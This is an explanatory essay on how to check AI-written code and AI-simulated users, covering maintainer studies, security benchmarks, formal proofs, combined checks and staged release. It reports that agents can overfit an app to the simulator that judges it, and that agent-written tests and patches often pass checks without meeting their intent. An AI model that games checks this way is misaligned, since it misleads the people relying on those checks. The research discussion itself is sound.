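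One safeguard is to limit the number of simulated answers. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) proposes keeping that number small enough that the margin of error stays wide enough to reflect the difference between the model and people.

A small human sample can also correct the simulation. The simplest way is a weighted average. If 42% of 50 real diners object, and past comparisons suggest that the simulation is worth six people, the combined estimate is

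(50 × 42% + 6 × 20%) / 56 ≈ 39.6%

On average, this is as accurate as asking 56 people. The weight has to come from earlier, similar questions, because one question can't show how reliable a simulation is.

Another way is to use a known answer to correct a related prediction. Suppose the simulation predicts that 25% would object if the last person always paid the extra cent, five points more than for the first person. Adding those five points to the real figure of 42% gives an estimate of 47%. This works if the model makes similar errors on both questions. According to Bang and colleagues, if the errors are of equal size and have a correlation of ρ, the correction multiplies the simulation's worth by

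1 / (2(1 − ρ))

With a correlation of 0.8, the correction makes the simulation equivalent to surveying 2.5 times as many people as before. At 0.5 there is no gain, and below that it makes the estimate worse. In a set of weekly polls, giving the best model the real results for half of a survey's questions raised its equivalent sample size on the other half from about 31 people to 50.

These results concern surveys, so a team would have to measure a simulation's errors separately for clicks or conversations. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated customers to compare many agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. Real usage data, which a new product doesn't have yet, can also improve the simulation. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) used 31,865 shopping sessions from 3,526 customers and found that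 a model trained on such data predicted people's next actions significantly better than one that was only prompted.

### Screening designs before people see them

Simulated users are most useful for finding problems that someone can then confirm. In one checkout process that Touir and colleagues tested, the main button moved after the form checked the user's entries, and simulated users kept going back and forth looking for it. A designer can confirm that the button moves and fix it, even if the simulated users don't behave like real people. Finding such problems early saves time because an A/B test typically takes three months to over a year to go from idea to decision, according to product managers interviewed by Lu and colleagues. The managers also said that teams compete for customers to test on.

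Models can also inspect an interface without simulating a user. *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (2025) reports that a model checking two apps against design rules found 73% and 77% of their usability problems, while five human experts together found 57% and 63%. The model was weaker at finding problems that spanned several screens.

A trial in which simulated users have no difficulty is much weaker evidence that people will have none. For a simple smartwatch interface, *AppLooper* (2026) reports that the similarity between the problems found by simulated and real users ranged from 35.7% to 100%, depending on the group and the type of problem. The system has simulated users try each new version of an app while agents develop it. If the agents keep revising the app until the simulated users have no difficulty, they may fit it to the behavior of the model that simulates them, much as repeated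 feedback from held-out tests can fit code to those tests.

A few real people are enough to find the most common problems. If a design stops one user in three, there is an 87% chance that it will stop at least one of five people. To have a 95% chance of seeing a problem that affects one user in 50, a team would need about 150 people. Simulated users could save the most effort on rare problems like this, but a simulation is also more likely to miss a problem that is rare because it affects a small group, such as people who use a screen reader.

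## Which parts of human review the checks can replace

None of these methods covers everything a code reviewer looks at, and people disagree about whether using several together makes reading the code unnecessary. Kleppmann expects people to stop reading AI-written code that comes with a proof, just as they don't read the machine code a compiler produces. The proof checker rejects an invalid proof no matter how the model produced it, so reading the code would add little.

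In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Lean's creator, de Moura, gives examples of flaws that code review and testing miss. The Heartbleed bug in the encryption library OpenSSL survived two years of code review and exposed the private communications of millions of people. An encryption library whose running time depends slightly on the secret key passes every test, but an attacker who measures the time can learn the key. A proof that the running time never depends on the key would rule this out.

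That proof would exist only if somebody had thought to require it. A person reading the code can notice a problem that no specification mentions, which is the best reason to keep people reading. Kleppmann accepts that the difficulty moves to the specification, but expects people to find writing one much easier than writing a proof. Someone also has to understand the code well enough to repair it. Supporters of proof can reply that reviewers often miss problems too. The loss from not reading depends on what reviewers find in code that has already passed its tests.

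### What maintainers reject in code that passes its tests

The research organisation METR has twice studied whether code that passes tests is ready to merge. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects, one of them Hypothesis, and passed the original developers' tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and found none that a project could merge as it stood. Only four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of them also had poor documentation. METR estimated that fixing the four would take 26 minutes each on average, compared with 1.3 hours for a person to do a typical task from scratch.

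The larger study, METR (2026), used actual maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. Four of them reviewed 296 AI-written patches for three Python projects, without knowing whether a person or a model wrote each one. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, and about nine in ten passed the automated tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68%. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Their reasons included poor style, breaking other code and failing to fix the problem.

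METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after review. The models are also more than a year old.

More recent evidence comes from *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), by Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Maintainers spent over 40 hours per task writing down what would make them accept or refuse a change. One task was to send every warning in a program through a new logging function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The output was the same, but if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new destination.

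On Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the harder version from October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. A change scores zero if it fails any essential condition. Otherwise, its score depends on how many conditions it meets, so these figures are not the share of changes that maintainers would merge. Many of the conditions cover things the request doesn't mention, such as fixing the same bug in a second place.

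Some of these objections can become automatic checks. Cognition runs an agent's new tests on the old code, where they should fail. This check is stricter than much human review. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for slow code and found that the tests in most merged fixes also passed on the unfixed code. Only one fix in nine included a test of the program's performance.

Other objections have nothing to do with the code. According to *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), the most common reason developers rejected agents' fixes was that they weren't relevant, followed by poor implementation. A test can't show that nobody wants the change. The recorded reasons are also incomplete. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), maintainers gave no explanation for 38.8% of rejections.

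### Security and maintenance

Passing tests is least informative about security. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions described what the software should do without mentioning security. Six models produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and resisted the attack for only 25.1%.

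The models did best on memory errors, which careful programming prevents, and avoided them in about a third of attempts. They almost never withheld data that a user shouldn't see, because the instructions didn't include access rules. Adding one sentence to the instructions to request secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 24.7% to 46.2%, but it hardly helped with these access faults. Someone has to decide who may see which data before any check can enforce the decision.

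Tools can find some of the other security holes. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026), a system attacks each patch before accepting it and sends any successful attack back to the coding agent so it can fix the patch. This made the code more secure in every combination of model and agent software the study reports, and the code mostly still worked.

Faults in code that nobody reads can also spread. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tested five agents on C and C++ projects, and all of them wrote less secure code when the surrounding code was insecure. A team that stops reading its agent's code may therefore get worse code from the same agent over time.

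The evidence on maintenance is less clear. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how closely new functions in one Python project resembled existing ones. Average similarity was 0.29 for agents' pull requests and 0.15 for people's. Duplicated code causes trouble when someone fixes a bug in one copy and misses the other. Across a larger set of projects, reviewers' comments on agents' work were less angry than those on people's. The researchers take this as a sign that reviewers overlook the duplication, but a polite comment can still ask the author to remove a duplicate.

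*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked 854,139 lines written by agents and people to see how soon somebody changed them. Code from agents that people supervised, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. Code from the more autonomous Devin was changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses that treated every line as independent. When the analyses allowed for similarities within each project, only three found this, no more than chance would produce. Survival is only a rough measure of quality, because code can also last when people are afraid to change it. People made most of the later changes to agents' code, so somebody usually had to understand it eventually.

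### How checks combine

Suppose that a team uses three checks, each of which misses 10% of faults. If they miss faults independently, all three miss only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Now suppose that 5% of faults come from a mistake in the specification that all three checks rely on. None of the checks can catch those, so together they miss

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 5.1%

More checks based on the same specification barely help, but a person who corrects the specification can help a lot:

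| Checks | Faults missed |
|---|---|
| Three independent checks | 0.1% |
| Three checks, with 5% of faults from a shared specification | 5.1% |
| Ten checks, with the same shared specification | 5.0% |
| Three checks, and a person who finds half of the specification faults | 2.6% |

Extra checks also cause more false alarms. If each one wrongly rejects 2% of good changes, independently of the others, three checks together reject about 6% and ten reject about 18%.

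The six models often failed on the same security tasks. All six failed on 56% of the tasks, whereas about 24% would have been expected if their failures had been independent. A second model can still help, since at least one of the six succeeded on 44% of the tasks, compared with 25.1% for the best model alone. However, the models were writing code rather than reviewing it, and a model that avoids a mistake won't necessarily detect it in another model's work.

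An extra check is therefore useful when it relies on something the other checks don't, such as a separate reading of the request, the real payment service instead of a clone, or a few customers. For the same reason, de Moura argues that a company selling the AI shouldn't also supply the verifier.

### One change from request to release

Suppose the friend who keeps paying the odd cent complains, and the restaurant asks for the friends to take turns paying it. An agent drafting the specification can look up whether the app stores earlier bills, but not whether the turns should start again when a fourth friend joins. The manager decides that they should.

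An article from the publisher O'Reilly recommends having another agent look for ways to meet a draft specification while violating its intent. In this example, the agent might find that "take turns" lets the app move the starting point by one person after every bill. If the first bill leaves two extra cents, Ana and Ben pay them. If the next leaves one, Ben pays again and has now paid two cents more than Cem. The manager therefore approves a more exact rule, under which no two friends' totals may differ by more than one cent over any series of bills for the same group.

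The coding agent writes the change, and Hypothesis tests the rule on random series of bills. Code that moves the starting point by one person fails on a bill of two cents followed by a bill of one cent. Three lunches at €10.00 would not have revealed the fault, because each leaves exactly one extra cent. The team also plants faults in the code to check that the tests detect them.

In a held-out scenario, a card is then declined and the friends pay again. The app should not count the second attempt as a new turn. If the app fails because the specification never mentioned declined cards, the manager has to decide the rule before the agent changes the code.

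The team proves only the critical core, which calculates the shares and records whose turn is next. The proof's invariant is that the code assigns extra cents to group members in turn, resuming each time where it stopped. If two bills for the same group can close at once, the team also model-checks the update. A programmer reviews how the app stores the turns, because later features will depend on that design and none of the properties covers it.

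Finally, the team releases the change to 1% of restaurants. Suppose the app handles a million bills a day and an undetected fault affects one bill in 10,000. A full release would produce about 100 wrong bills a day. The 1% release would produce about one a day, with a 63% chance of at least one on the first day. A runtime check restores the old version if the shares don't match the bill. It can't detect an unfair order of turns, so someone also has to read complaints before deciding whether to release the change everywhere.

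Restoring the old version doesn't refund anyone or recover leaked data. Gradual release therefore works better for faults that show up quickly and are easy to put right than for security holes, which may go unnoticed until someone exploits them.

### Which evidence suits which software

How much evidence a program needs depends on how much harm a fault would do. That estimate should include harm to users, since Kleppmann notes that they often suffer from bugs that don't hurt the developer. The kind of evidence available depends on how precisely someone can say what the program should do.

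| Software | Cost of a fault | How well someone can state what is correct | Suitable evidence | What people should examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser for uploaded files | High, because attackers choose the input | Very well, if the format has a standard | Fuzzing, round-trip properties and a proof | The specification, including size limits |
| Payment ledger | High | Well for sums and balances, less well for disputes | Properties, model checking, simulation and a proof of the core | Refund rules, access rights and the design |
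| User interface | Usually moderate | Poorly | Testing agents, simulated users for screening, then real users | The interface and how people use it |
| Throwaway script | Low, if it only reads data | Often only by looking at the result | A run on a small sample | The output |

The parser is the best candidate for skipping human code review. De Moura would start with similar software, such as cryptography, compression, storage engines and compilers, because so many other programs depend on it. A proof can show that the ledger's arithmetic is correct, but not that a refund rule is fair. Reading an interface's code is a poor way to find out whether people can use it.

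These categories depend on what the program does, not on its size. A ten-line script that deletes old customer records needs more care than a long one that draws a chart. O'Reilly's article suggests detailed specifications for predictable work, such as moving data between systems. For exploratory work, it suggests stating only what must be true, what must not happen and which decisions need a person.

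### What two companies report

A Place for Mom, which helps families find care for older relatives, has used agents to build its Grace platform from the start. AAIF, an industry body for AI agents, reports that the team opened 3,478 pull requests in ten months and merged 2,822 of them, or 81%. Several agents reviewed each pull request in ten stages. This is the company's own account, in an article promoting a conference talk by one of its engineers. The merge rate doesn't measure whether the changes were correct, and the article gives no count of faults.

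The engineer, Austin Brown, calls one drawback of working this way "comprehension debt". Someone can now release in two hours what used to take two days, but may not understand the software well enough to fix it if it breaks overnight.

Pandey's *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard* describes a much smaller piece of work at Salesforce, in which agents added a control to a tool for designing mobile apps. A compliance matrix linked each requirement in the specification to the code that met it and the test that checked it. Several agents then reviewed the result, and a judge agent could overturn a pass but not a failure.

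The agents asked a person only one question, which was whether the app should clear the whole value or keep the fixed part when a user disconnects a field from its data. The team chose to clear the whole value. This contradicted the draft specification, so the agents revised the requirements and tests before continuing. Pandey reports more than 4,500 passing tests, but not how many covered the new control. A second task needed no human decisions.

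Two tasks are too few to show how often the process fails. The matrix can reveal a requirement that has no test, but not one that nobody wrote. It helps trace faults afterwards because it records what the team agreed and what evidence they had.

### Who answers for a fault nobody read

If the app overcharges a customer, the customer will complain to the restaurant, and the restaurant to the company that made the app. Neither can pass the complaint on to the agent. Stanford Law School points out that legal liability is still unsettled.

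Inside the company, responsibility can easily become unclear. AAIF describes a case in which one agent adds an outside library, another builds on it and a third releases the result before anyone understands what has entered the system. In the bill-splitting example, the manager is responsible for the rule about turns, the programmer for how the app stores turns, and whoever approved the full release for judging the evidence good enough. A team that skips reading the code needs to name these people before the release, and at least one of them has to be able to repair the code.
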